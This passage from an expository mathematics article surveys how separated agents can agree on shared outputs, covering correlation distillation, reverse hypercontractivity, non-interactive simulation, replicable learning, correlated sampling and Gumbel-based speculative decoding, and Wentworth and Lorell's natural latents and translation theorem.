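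Chan and colleagues proved that copying is close to the best rule when the alphabet is large. No rule for k symbols matches with probability above (1 − ε)ᵏ(1 + δ)ᵏ, where δ shrinks to zero as the alphabet grows. Hamming balls do much worse than copying in this setting. The hypercontractive inequality also must weaken as symbols become rarer, because the strings that begin with one particular symbol form a tiny set, yet at least a fraction 1 − ε of them stay in that set after noise is applied.

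Even for agreeing on one fair bit, the best rule depends on the kind of noise. Suppose Bob sees each of Alice's coin flips with probability 0.4 and otherwise sees a blank. If both use the first flip, and Bob guesses when it is blank, they match 70% of the time. If they take a majority vote over a very long string, with Bob counting only the flips he can see, they match 71.8% of the time. Ryan O'Donnell and John Wright conjectured in 2012 that, for any odd number of flips, majority is the best rule whenever Bob's chance of seeing each flip is below one half.

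Ivanisvili and Xie refuted this in 2025, with help from a large language model, by finding a better rule for five flips, a vote in which two flips count double. The gain over simple majority is 0.06 percentage points when Bob sees 40% of the flips, according to a formula in Kamath and colleagues. They show that a similar weighted vote beats majority for every odd n from five upwards when Bob's chance of seeing a flip is above about 4/n². Majority is optimal when that chance is below about 2/n². They now conjecture that no rule beats the limit that majority approaches on long strings, which would make 71.8% the optimum in this example.

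### Many players

Majority voting matters more when there are many players. In the "cosmic source" problem, each player sees a separate noisy copy of one random string, and all must output the same fair bit. If everyone reports the first bit of their copy, the chance that they all agree falls exponentially with the number of players. At q = 0.1, it is 0.003% for 100 players. If everyone instead reports the majority of a very long string, the chance is about 7% for 100 players and 1.8% for 1,000. For three players, however, reporting the first bit is best.

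Mossel, O'Donnell and colleagues (2006), in *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality*, found how fast the best possible agreement falls. It decays as m^(−ν), up to factors that change more slowly than any power of m, where

ν = 1/(1 − 2q)² − 1.

At q = 0.1, ν is 0.5625, so ten times as many players means roughly a quarter of the agreement.

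The exponent comes from the rare occasions when the source string is so lopsided that nobody gets the majority wrong. If the source has t standard deviations more heads than average, a player's copy has an excess of 0.8t on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A player therefore errs only if their copy deviates from that average by at least 0.8t/0.6 = 1.33t standard deviations in the wrong direction. With m players, at least one is likely to err unless 1.33t is at least about √(2 ln m). The source string is that lopsided with probability about e^(−t²/2), or about m^(−0.5625).

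To show that no rule does better, Mossel and colleagues used *reverse hypercontractivity*, an inequality Christer Borell proved in 1982. Ordinary hypercontractivity gives an upper bound on the probability that a string in a set is still in that set after noise flips some of its bits. The reverse inequality gives a lower bound on the probability that noise moves a string from one set into another. For example, if two sets each contain a third of all strings, and noise flips each bit of a random string from the first set with probability 0.3, the result lands in the second set at least 7.7% of the time, however long the strings are.

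In the many-player problem, the first set contains the source strings for which everyone always or nearly always outputs 1. The second is the half of all strings for which a player outputs 0. If the first set has a small probability σ and the source string is in it, each player's string falls in the second set with a probability of roughly σ^(1/ν) or more. With m players, at least one will probably output 0 unless σ^(1/ν) is at most about 1/m, so σ can be no larger than about m^(−ν). Mossel and colleagues note that ordinary hypercontractivity, applied directly, only caps agreement at a constant that does not fall with m.

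The best rule also depends on how the copies are made. If the players stand in a line and each receives a noisy copy of the previous player's string, using the first flip is always best. In some branching networks, the players do better if they don't all use the same rule. Those clustered around one hub should use majority, while those along a line should use the first flip.

*On Reverse Hypercontractivity* (Mossel, Oleszkiewicz and Sen, 2011) extended the power law to dice. The source is a series of fair die throws, and each player must output one face, with all faces equally likely. The best chance of unanimity lies between two powers of the number of players, and the exponents depend on the noise but not on the number of faces. The ordinary hypercontractive inequality weakens as the number of faces grows, but the reverse inequality holds uniformly for any number of faces.

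### Producing a chosen joint distribution

Sometimes the players do not want identical outputs. Suppose Alice and Bob each decide whether to stand watch, and the post must never be empty. They want each of the three remaining outcomes to have probability 1/3: both watch, only Alice does, or only Bob does. In *non-interactive simulation*, the players have unlimited draws from a source, may each use private random bits, and try to give their pair of outputs a target joint distribution. They succeed if they can make the *total variation distance* from the target as small as they like. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

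Extracting identical fair bits is one special case. In another, the source is identical fair bits and the players must use them to produce an arbitrary target. They can always do this, and the number of shared bits they need per pair of outputs is the Wyner common information.

A first test is to compare maximal correlations, because the target pair's maximal correlation cannot exceed the source pair's. This test settles the question when each pair consists of a bit and a noisy copy of it. If the source's two bits differ with probability q, the players can produce any noisier pair by adding noise to one output, but not a cleaner one.

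The watch rota shows that a source can pass the test and still be unable to produce the target distribution. The rota's maximal correlation is 1/2, so a noisy-copy source passes whenever q is at most 1/4. Kamath and Anantharam (2015), in *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions*, proved that Alice and Bob still cannot produce the rota at any positive q. Alice would have to stay away on a set of strings with probability about 1/3, and Bob on another set of the same probability, but they must almost never stay away together. By reverse hypercontractivity, they both stay away with probability at least about (1/3)^(1/q). At q = 0.1 this bound is only 1 in 59,049, but it does not shrink as they use more data.

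Kamath and Anantharam turned this argument into a general test. Every source satisfies the hypercontractive inequality for some pairs of exponents, and the reverse inequality for some pairs below 1. These inequalities still hold after extra draws and separate processing, so a target that violates any of them cannot be simulated. For noisy-copy sources, the test rules out everything that maximal correlation does, and more. A target that passes may still be impossible to simulate. Kamath and Anantharam also give examples with three players in which any two can produce their part of the target, but all three together cannot produce the whole.

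A complete answer would need a way to tell when more data have stopped helping. *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan, 2016) discusses a source in which (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are equally likely. From one draw, with private randomness, the players can produce fair bits that match 62.5% of the time. With many draws they can reach 66.7%. Maximal correlation gives an upper bound of 75%, but nobody knew at the time whether the players could reach 74.5%. If another source gave perfectly correlated data only once in a million draws, the players would need about a million draws before their agreement improved much.

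Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan proved that an algorithm can settle such questions approximately when each output is a single bit. Given a tolerance δ, it distinguishes targets the players can approach to within δ from targets they cannot approach even to within 8δ. Its main step computes a number of draws beyond which extra data make almost no difference, which leaves only finitely many rules to check. The running time is doubly exponential in a polynomial of 1/δ and properties of the source. Ghazi and colleagues did not run the algorithm on the 74.5% question.

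Their proof also shows that a near-optimal rule for one bit combines the two earlier strategies, singling out a few draws and taking a vote of the others. A few draws may have a large influence on the output, as the first flip does under copying. Once those are fixed, each remaining draw has little influence, and the players can do almost as well by averaging the remaining draws and reporting whether the average is above a threshold.

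*Non interactive simulation of correlated distributions is decidable* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2017) extended the result to outputs with any finite number of values. This was harder because Borell's theorem on thresholds covers only two values. The paper's bound on the number of draws is computable but grows as fast as the Ackermann function, which is faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Dimension Reduction for Polynomials over Gaussian Space and Applications* (Ghazi, Kamath and Raghavendra, 2017) obtained better bounds by a simpler method.

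Wang (2026), in *Polynomial Sample Complexity of Noninteractive Simulation over Finite Alphabets*, reduced the number of draws needed to a polynomial. For a fixed source, if Alice's output has *a* possible values and Bob's has *b*, then *C*(*ab*/δ)ᴱ draws are enough to come within δ of any target they can approach arbitrarily closely, where *C* and *E* depend only on the source. The exponents are still large. For one biased binary source and one-bit outputs, Wang obtains an exponent just under 19, so halving the error could multiply the number of draws that guarantees it by about half a million.

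### What a few messages would buy

If Alice can send messages, she can tell Bob what he is missing. For Bob to recover all her data, she must send about H(X|Y) bits per draw. In the coloured ball example, this is half a bit, because she tells Bob whether she saw a glint when the ball is green and sends nothing otherwise. They then share two bits per draw on average instead of 1.5.

For the noisy-copy source, H(X|Y) is h(q), or about 0.469 bits at q = 0.1. Given Bob's n flips, Alice's string is almost certainly one of about 2^(0.469n) candidates. She can send the parities of agreed groups of her flips, each of which rules out about half of the remaining candidates, until only the true one is left. *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues, 2014) uses error-correcting codes in this way to reach near-certain agreement on k bits with about h(q)k bits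 of communication. Agreeing on 100 bits at q = 0.1 takes about 47 bits of communication, plus an overhead that becomes negligible for long strings.

A different hundred-bit output might need a shorter message, but at q = 0.1 Alice must still send at least 36 bits if they are to match almost every time. Kamath and Anantharam discuss a result showing that Bob's data contain at most (1 − 2q)² times as much information as Alice's about anything she computes from her flips. At q = 0.1 this is 64%, so Bob starts with at most 64 bits of information about a hundred-bit output, and Alice must supply the rest.

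Shorter messages give partial agreement. Suppose Alice sends c bits and the outputs then match with probability γ. Without the message, Bob could guess it at random, and he would be right with probability 2⁻ᶜ. The players would therefore match in silence with probability at least γ2⁻ᶜ. Bogdanov and Mossel's argument still works when only Alice's output is uniform, so

γ ≤ 2^(c − kq/(1 − q)).

Each bit Alice sends can at most double the upper bound on the probability that they agree. For a hundred bits at q = 0.1, a ten-bit message raises this bound from 0.00045 to 0.46, so she needs to send at least 11 bits before they can agree more than half the time. Canonne and colleagues use a similar method to convert protocols with messages into protocols without them. Since the probability of agreement without messages falls exponentially with k, the communication needed for any fixed level of agreement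 must grow in proportion to k.

Limiting the number of turns can greatly increase the number of bits the players must exchange. According to *Communication-Rounds Tradeoffs for Common Randomness and Secret Key Generation* (2018), for some sources the players can create common random bits by exchanging r messages, each about log n bits long, where n grows with the size of their data. With only half as many turns, they need to exchange nearly n bits.

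## How can observers agree when each has only an estimate?

In the problems so far, Alice and Bob knew the joint distribution of their data. Now suppose each flips the same coin 10,000 times, and it lands heads with an unknown probability p. Alice's flips X and Bob's flips Y are independent given p, so they are related only through p. Alice and Bob want reports that are both accurate and identical. If the coin is fair and each reports the fraction of heads, the reports usually differ by less than one percentage point, but they are identical only about 0.6% of the time.

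Computer scientists study this problem as *replicability*. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) note that the biotechnology company Amgen could replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in haematology and oncology. They ask for algorithms that return exactly the same result when rerun on fresh data from the same source.

### Why fixed rounding fails

Suppose Alice and Bob round their estimates to the nearest tenth. If p = 0.5, the nearest boundaries are 0.45 and 0.55. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.005, so both boundaries are ten standard deviations away and the reports practically always match. But if p = 0.55, each estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of the boundary, so the reports match only about half the time. More flips narrow the range of p where the reports often differ, but when p is exactly on a boundary, they still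 match only about half the time.

No cleverer rule avoids this. The probability that Alice gives a particular report changes continuously with p. Suppose that for every p, some report had a probability above one half. That report would have to stay the same as p moved from 0 to 1, because its probability would have to fall to one half before another's could exceed one half. Alice would then favour the same report for a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. So at some p, none of her reports has a probability above one half. Bob's flips are independent of hers, so at that p he matches her at most half the time, whatever rule he uses.

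Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning*, make the argument in small steps. If two coins' probabilities of heads differ by 1/(10n), the total variation distance between n flips of one and n flips of the other is at most 0.1. A report that has probability 2/3 for the first coin therefore has probability at least 0.56 for the second, so no other report can have probability 2/3 for the second coin. If every coin has a report with probability at least 2/3, repeating this step from one coin to the next shows that the report must be the same from one end of the scale to the other.

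### How many different reports are needed

If Alice and Bob can't guarantee a single report, they can aim for a short list that almost always contains their reports. For one coin, two entries are enough. To be accurate to within ε, each estimates p to within ε/2 and rounds to the nearest multiple of ε. For a given coin, the rounded estimates can take only two values.

Dixon and colleagues prove that m + 1 is the smallest number of entries that is enough for m coins. Rounding each coin's estimate separately could give 2ᵐ different reports, because that many cells of an ordinary grid meet at a corner. Their scheme arranges the cells more like brickwork. Four tiles meet at each corner in a plain grid of squares, but shifting every second row by half a tile means that at most three meet at any point. In m dimensions, a suitable arrangement of cubes has at most m + 1 near any point. The scheme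 requires each estimate to be about m times more precise, which takes about m² times as many flips per coin.

*Replicability and Stability in Learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) relates the length of the list to how often the agents can agree. A learning rule has *global stability* ρ if, for every source of data, it produces some single output with probability at least ρ. The paper shows that the best achievable ρ is exactly 1/L, where L is the length of the shortest list that works. If the output almost always comes from a list of L entries, some entry must have a probability of about 1/L or more. Conversely, given a rule with global stability ρ, an agent can split the data into many batches, apply the rule to each, and report the most frequent output. That output almost always has a probability of about ρ or more under the rule, and only about 1/ρ outputs can be that likely, so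 they form a list of about that length.

Alice and Bob may therefore rarely agree when they have many quantities to report. With 100 coins the shortest list has 101 entries, so for some combination of biases they agree at most about 1% of the time. Chase and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that sees examples drawn with unknown frequencies and must then label each of m items yes or no. The shortest list for this problem has exactly m entries. Their proof uses the Poincaré–Miranda theorem, which extends the continuity argument above from one coin to many dimensions.

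How the possible answers are arranged matters more than how many there are. If the learner must find a cut-off on an ordered scale with finitely many points, a list of two answers is enough, however many points the scale has.

### A shared random grid

Although shared randomness would have made extraction trivial, Impagliazzo and colleagues allow it here because random bits contain no information about the coin and so don't make this task trivial. They call an algorithm replicable if two runs on independent samples, *with the same internal random bits*, return the same output with high probability.

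Alice and Bob can round their estimates of a number to a randomly positioned grid. Before making their estimates, they choose a shared offset uniformly between 0 and w, and place boundaries at the offset and at intervals of w above it. Each then reports the midpoint of the cell that contains their estimate. If the estimates are δ apart, with δ less than w, a boundary falls between them with probability δ/w.

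If Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin 10,000 times, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √2 ≈ 0.0071. The average size of the difference is √(2/π) times that, or 0.0056, so on a random grid of width w = 0.1 they disagree about 5.6% of the time. The rate is almost the same at p = 0.55, where fixed rounding failed half the time. Because the random grid spreads the risk evenly over all coins, it does worse at p = 0.5 than the fixed grid, which hardly ever failed there.

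Once the offset is known, the risk of disagreement is uneven again. For about three offsets in four, no boundary is close to p and the reports match more than 99% of the time. Most failures come from the few offsets that put a boundary next to p, and Alice and Bob cannot tell in advance which those are.

The average gap between estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving the disagreement rate takes four times as many flips. Reaching a 1% rate on the same grid would take about 318,000 flips each. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of 1/(τ²r²) flips for accuracy τ and disagreement rate r, compared with 1/τ² for accuracy alone.

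A simpler task shows why. Alice and Bob need only report whether p is above or below one half, and they must be right when it is at least τ away. For any fixed random bits, the probability of reporting "above" must rise from near 0 to near 1 as p goes from 1/2 − τ to 1/2 + τ. The two often disagree on coins within about 1/√n of the point where this probability passes one half, and those coins make up about 1/(τ√n) of the interval. Changing the random bits can move this point, but there is always one in the interval, so for some coin the probability of disagreement, averaged over the random bits, is at least about 1/(τ√n).

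Alice and Bob need very few shared bits to agree. With one shared coin flip, they can choose between two grids, one shifted by half a cell from the other. No p is near a boundary of both grids, so with enough data they agree at least 75% of the time. Hopkins and Moran (2025) prove a general rule in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*. If the best global stability without shared bits is ρ, agreeing more than half the time takes between log₂(1/ρ) and log₂(1/ρ) + 1 shared bits. For 100 coins, ρ is 1/101, so seven bits are needed. Reducing the probability of disagreement to r takes at most about log₂(1/ρ) + log₂(1/r) bits.

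### One draw each from different distributions

Sometimes each agent's estimate is a probability distribution, and the agent must draw one item from it. Suppose Alice's distribution P gives three items probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, while Bob's distribution Q gives each 1/3. Their total variation distance d, which is half the sum of |P(i) − Q(i)|, is 1/3. If Alice and Bob draw independently, they match with probability 1/3. Someone who knew both distributions could arrange the draws to match with probability 1 − d, or 2/3, the maximum for any method.

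Alice and Bob each know only their own distribution, but they can still do well with shared randomness, in a task known as *correlated sampling*. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure due to Thomas Holenstein. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. Alice and Bob share a long list of random pairs (i, u), where i is an item chosen uniformly and u is a uniform number between 0 and 1.
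2. Alice goes down the list to the first pair with u < P(i), and outputs that i.
3. Bob goes down the same list to the first pair with u < Q(i), and outputs that i.

The pairs are like darts thrown at a bar chart. Alice stops at the first dart that lands inside one of her bars. Her bars have a total area of 1, so she outputs item i with probability P(i), as required. Now take the first dart that lands inside a bar of either player. The region covered by at least one player's bars has area Σ max(P(i), Q(i)) = 1 + d, and the region covered by both has area Σ min(P(i), Q(i)) = 1 − d. If the dart is in the overlap, both players stop there and match. So

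Pr(disagree) ≤ 1 − (1 − d)/(1 + d) = 2d/(1 + d).

This bound is never more than twice the minimum possible, and it does not depend on the number of items. In the example, it guarantees a match at least half the time. The actual probability of a match is 7/12, because the player who stops second sometimes picks the same item anyway.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give a short proof that no procedure improves on the bound for every pair of distributions. The proof uses m + 1 items and m + 1 distributions, where the i-th distribution is uniform over every item except i. Any two of these are at distance d = 1/m. Once the shared random bits are fixed, the procedure has one output for each distribution. These outputs cannot all be the same, because every item has probability zero under one of the distributions. So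 at least two outputs differ, and each of the other m − 1 outputs must differ from at least one of those two. At least m of the m(m + 1)/2 pairs are therefore mismatched, a fraction of at least 2/(m + 1). This holds for any random bits, so it also holds on average, and some pair of distributions must lead to a mismatch with probability at least 2/(m + 1), which equals 2d/(1 + d).

That proof assumes that Alice and Bob follow the same procedure and that 1/d is a whole number. The earlier proof by Bavarian and colleagues needs neither assumption. They give each player a random set that contains each item independently with probability 1 − d, and require only that each player name a member of their own set. Alice's best reply to any rule of Bob's is to name the member of her set that he names most often, which amounts to following a fixed ranking of the items. Bob's best reply to that is to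 follow the same ranking. Adding the probabilities that both name the first-ranked item, the second-ranked item and so on shows that they agree with probability at most (1 − d)/(1 + d). For large sets, the uniform distributions on the two sets are almost exactly d apart, so the bound also applies to correlated sampling.

The bound is a worst case. Daliri and colleagues show that another simple procedure, *Gumbel sampling*, always does at least as well as the darts. Alice and Bob share one uniform random number uᵢ for each item. Alice outputs the item with the smallest −ln(uᵢ)/P(i), and Bob outputs the one with the smallest −ln(uᵢ)/Q(i). In the three-item example, their outputs match 2/3 of the time, which is the maximum. With only two items, the procedure always reaches the maximum. If Alice and Bob can send a few messages, about log(n/ε) bits are enough to come within ε of the maximum for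 any two distributions on n items.

Correlated sampling gives another route to replicability. Some randomised algorithms have almost the same output distribution on nearly every sample from a given source. If Alice and Bob run such an algorithm on separate samples, their output distributions are usually close, and correlated sampling turns these into outputs that usually match. *Stability is Stable* (2023) proves a general result of this kind, but notes that every known sampling procedure takes exponential time in the worst case. With the darts, for example, each throw has only a 1/n chance of landing in Alice's bars, and n is enormous if the items are all possible settings of a model. For the related problem in which each agent picks k items out of n, *Dimension-Free Correlated Sampling for the Hypersimplex* (2025) gives a method whose disagreement, relative to the distance between the agents'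 inputs, grows with log k and not with n.

### Speculative decoding

These methods now speed up text generation in language models. A model normally needs a full pass through the network to produce each token (a word or part of a word). In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from its own. Alice is the small model, with distribution P, and Bob is the large one, with distribution Q.

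The standard method passes P to the large model, so that each drafted token matches with probability 1 − d. The text still has the right distribution, but the exact words depend on the drafter, even with a fixed random seed. This makes results harder to reproduce and software harder to debug. Daliri and colleagues use Gumbel sampling instead. The large model's token then depends only on Q and the seed, so replacing the drafter changes the speed but not the text. When they asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model a question about NP-hard problems, the standard method gave three different answers, one with no drafter and one with each of two drafters, while their method gave the same answer every time.

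In the worst case, this is slower. If d = 0.2 at every token, the standard method yields about five tokens per pass with long drafts, while the correlated-sampling bound guarantees only three. But in tests on real token distributions from two Gemma models, Gumbel sampling's acceptance rate often came close to 1 − d.

The large model has more chances to match when there are several drafts. If all the drafts use the same random numbers, they are identical. If each draft uses its own numbers and the large model shares only one draft's, the others match only by luck. In *Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples*, Rowan, Phan and Khisti (2025) give each draft its own set of numbers and have the large model use, for each token, the smallest −ln(u) across all the sets. With eight drafts, this was 5% to 13% faster than standard single-draft decoding on three sets of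 tasks, while the single-draft method of Daliri and colleagues was about as fast as the standard one. However, the guarantee is weaker, because the drafter can still affect the text through the tokens it proposes.

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes*, recover most of what was lost. In their method, once the number of accepted tokens is fixed, the drafter has no further influence on the text. Their upper bound on the chance that every draft misses falls exponentially with the number of drafts, while Rowan and colleagues' bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number. In practice, the two methods perform similarly. On one news-summarising task with eight drafts, they averaged 3.41 and 3.38 accepted tokens per step.

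Liu and colleagues also use the shared random numbers as a watermark. A secret key generates the numbers, and anyone with the key can check whether a text's tokens fit the numbers better than expected by chance. Replacing the drafter changed the detection rate by less than one percentage point, while the rate for an earlier watermarking method designed to preserve speed changed by 12 to 22 points.

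The same idea works for models that do not write from left to right. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) applies Gumbel sampling to image generation, where it helps keep early guesses unchanged between revisions. *On the SPOT* (Shlomi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which start from a block of blanks and can fill them in any order.

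Shlomi and colleagues also measured how much the shared numbers help, using 100 programming problems and different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the model picked its most likely token 99% of the time, and sharing made almost no difference: decoding took 58.5 passes with shared numbers and 58.6 without. Sharing reduced the number of passes from 79 to 71 at temperature 1.5, and from 258 to 187 at temperature 2. But the model solved 42% of the problems at temperature 1, 11% at 1.5 and none at 2, so in this test sharing helped most when the model performed worst.

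## When must one agent's hidden variable be a function of another's?

In translation, Alice and Bob each have a model of both X and Y. The two models give every pair of observations the same probability, but they may explain the data with different latents. Quine (1975) gives an example in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, which Johannesson (2022) discusses in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*. If we switch the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory of physics, the new theory contradicts the old one but makes the same predictions. We can translate between the two theories by swapping those words, so Quine thought most people would call them one theory in different words.

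Quine then asked whether our theory of the world also has rivals that make the same predictions but that no reinterpretation of terms could reconcile with it. He left the question open. Johannesson proves that every consistent theory has such rivals if it posits infinitely many unobservable entities and a computer program could list its axioms. The result holds on several definitions of "same predictions" and "same theory". The two rival explanations of the noisy-copy source are a small probabilistic analogue, because neither agent's latent is a function of the other's.

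Rival explanations of the same data can have something in common. In a textbook example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Several combinations add up to $10, but all of them include an even number of apples, because the oranges always cost an even number of dollars. Wentworth and Lorell look for the equivalent in probabilistic models, a variable that every explanation of the data must contain. One practical reason to expect such a variable is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already narrowed down what a word could mean.

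### Mediation and redundancy

A latent *mediates* between X and Y if X and Y are independent given it. Suppose X is one batch of rolls of a loaded die and Y is another. Each batch helps predict the other, because both are evidence of how the die is loaded. But once you know the probability of each face, one batch doesn't help predict the other, so the die's bias is a mediator. The mediation error of a latent Λ is I(X;Y|Λ), which is zero when Λ mediates exactly.

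A mediator can contain more information than necessary. For example, the die's bias together with tomorrow's weather is also a mediator. X itself is a mediator too because, as *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) notes, X is constant given its own value, and a constant is independent of everything.

A variable Λ′ is *redundant* if X alone determines it and Y alone determines it, so that Λ′ = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can read off any small patch of the bicycle's frame. The redundancy errors H(Λ′|X) and H(Λ′|Y) measure the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when you know only X or only Y. A redundant variable can contain too little information. For example, a constant is always redundant but contains no information.

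Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it is both a mediator and redundant. Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Let X and Y be the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions, each containing a great many molecules. Either region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates nearly agree. Given the temperature, the details of one region provide almost no information about the details of the other, so the temperature is very nearly a natural latent. The colour of the ball in the earlier example is exactly a natural latent, since both pictures show it and the glints are independent given it.

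### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe that carries all the information X and Y share, so anything fully present in both X and Y must have gone through it.

1. Fix any value λ of Λ. Given λ, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are independent too.
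2. Let r be the probability, given λ, that f(X) equals some particular value v. Since f(X) and g(Y) are always equal, r is also the probability that both equal v.
3. By independence, the probability that both equal v is r². So r = r², which means that r is 0 or 1.
4. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value given λ. Pairing each λ with that value gives the function.

The proof also shows how to construct the function, which maps each value of Λ to f(x) for any x that can occur with it. Every such x gives the same f(x).

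Real data rarely meet either condition exactly. The approximate version of the theorem bounds how much uncertainty about Λ′ remains for someone who knows Λ:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ′|X) + H(Λ′|Y).

Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger (2009), in *Linear rank inequalities on five or more variables*, proved this inequality for an unrelated purpose, the study of how entropies compare with the dimensions of vector spaces. Their method is to start with I(X;Y|Λ) and replace first X and then Y with Λ′, keeping track of the cost. In outline:

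1. Λ′ on its own cannot carry more information about Y than X and Λ′ together, so I(Λ′;Y|Λ) ≤ I(X,Λ′;Y|Λ).
2. The right-hand side splits into I(X;Y|Λ), which is what X says about Y, and I(Λ′;Y|X,Λ), which is what Λ′ adds.
3. The added part is at most H(Λ′|X), because Λ′ cannot contribute more than the uncertainty about it that X leaves. So replacing X with Λ′ costs at most H(Λ′|X).
4. By the same argument, replacing Y with Λ′ costs at most H(Λ′|Y). The left-hand side is now I(Λ′;Λ′|Λ), the information Λ′ has about itself, which is H(Λ′|Λ).

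None of the three terms can have a smaller weight. Suppose Λ is constant, so it explains none of the entropy of Λ′. If X, Y and Λ′ are all the same fair coin flip, Λ′ has one bit of entropy, I(X;Y|Λ) is one bit, and the other two terms are zero. If X and Y are independent fair coin flips, Λ′ still has one bit of entropy when it equals either flip. The only nonzero term is then H(Λ′|X) if Λ′ is Y, or H(Λ′|Y) if Λ′ is X, and it is also one bit.

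Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead. They draw arrows from Λ to X and Y, then attach a copy of Λ′ to each of X and Y. They measure each diagram's error as a KL divergence, which for these diagrams reduces to the same mutual information and conditional entropies as above. The copy attached to X adds at most H(Λ′|X) to the error, and the copy attached to Y adds at most H(Λ′|Y). In the resulting diagram, the two copies are independent given Λ, which is possible only if Λ determines Λ′. They state the total error as the mediation error plus twice a common upper bound on the two redundancy errors.

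The post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, which gives another entropy proof, raises the possible objection that H(Λ′|Λ) only makes sense if the two latents have a joint distribution, but Alice's model contains only her latent and Bob's contains only his. If Λ′ is exactly redundant, there is no problem, because Λ′ is f(X) and both models contain X. Otherwise, a joint distribution has to be chosen, for example by drawing each latent separately given X and Y. The bound holds for any choice that leaves each agent's own model unchanged, since each term on the right involves only one of the latents. For doubters, the post suggests working with particular values instead of random variables, and replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The proof is then almost the same.

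### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains all of its information. Because it mediates, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values.

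In the gas example, the temperature is not the only mediator. The temperature together with an unrelated die roll is also a mediator, as is the complete trajectory of all the gas between the two regions. Each of these determines the temperature. Whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant but is not a mediator, and the temperature determines it. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* describes the two properties using two batches of a thousand die rolls. The bias is the smallest summary of the information the first batch gives about the second, and the largest piece of information that one can calculate from either batch separately.

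In the approximate case, the errors add. If two latents each have a mediation error of 0.01 bits and redundancy errors of 0.01 bits, then each leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the other.

The largest redundant variable is the common part from extraction. An exact natural latent must therefore be the common part, up to relabelling, so one exists only if the common part also mediates. The noisy-copy source fails this condition because its common part is a constant.

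Uniqueness depends on the strict form of redundancy. In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell required only that Y add nothing about the latent for someone who knows X, and vice versa. Under that condition, a coin's bias is at least approximately a natural latent over a long series of flips. So is the bias together with a roll of an unrelated die, or together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some day in 2033. All three latents give the same information about the flips, but the die roll is not a function of the rainfall. The strict condition excludes such additions because neither batch of flips reveals the die roll, so including it would add log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, to each redundancy error.

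Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties might explain why different minds settle on the same concepts. If a system has to predict Y from X through a narrow channel, it saves space by carrying only the smallest mediator. If it has to keep working when any one input is unreliable, it does better to track redundant variables. They present this as intuition. The theorem doesn't establish it, because it only covers which latents determine which others. A learner with plenty of capacity could use a much larger mediator and predict just as well.

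### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's set-up has three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give X and Y the same joint distribution, though they may disagree about any other part of the world.
- They divide the data into X and Y in the same way.
- Each agent's latent mediates between X and Y within that agent's own model.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he has, if and only if her latent is natural.

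The "if" half is the fact that a natural latent is the smallest mediator. Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so his determines hers. The shared joint distribution matters here, because the proof needs f(X) and g(Y) to be equal in Bob's model as well as in Alice's. (If the distributions differ even slightly, the argument is more delicate.)

The "only if" half assumes that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could have. X and Y are themselves mediators, so Bob could use either as his latent. For example, he would be using X if he treated Alice's camera picture as the basic fact and his own as derived from it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X and also a function of Y, which is the redundancy condition. It already satisfies mediation by assumption.

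Both halves also hold approximately, but their bounds differ by a factor of two. If every exact mediator leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then X and Y each do too, so both her redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, if both redundancy errors are at most ε, any exact mediator leaves at most 2ε bits. When Bob's latent mediates only approximately, the bound is the sum of his mediation error and her two redundancy errors. For example, if his mediation error is 0.01 bits and her redundancy errors are 0.02 and 0.03 bits, his latent leaves at most 0.06 bits of uncertainty about hers.

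#### Why Alice's latent must mediate

Alice's own mediation error does not appear in that sum. The guarantee by itself is equivalent to redundancy, so Wentworth and Lorell have to assume mediation separately. Without that assumption, Alice could choose a constant, which is a function of any variable.

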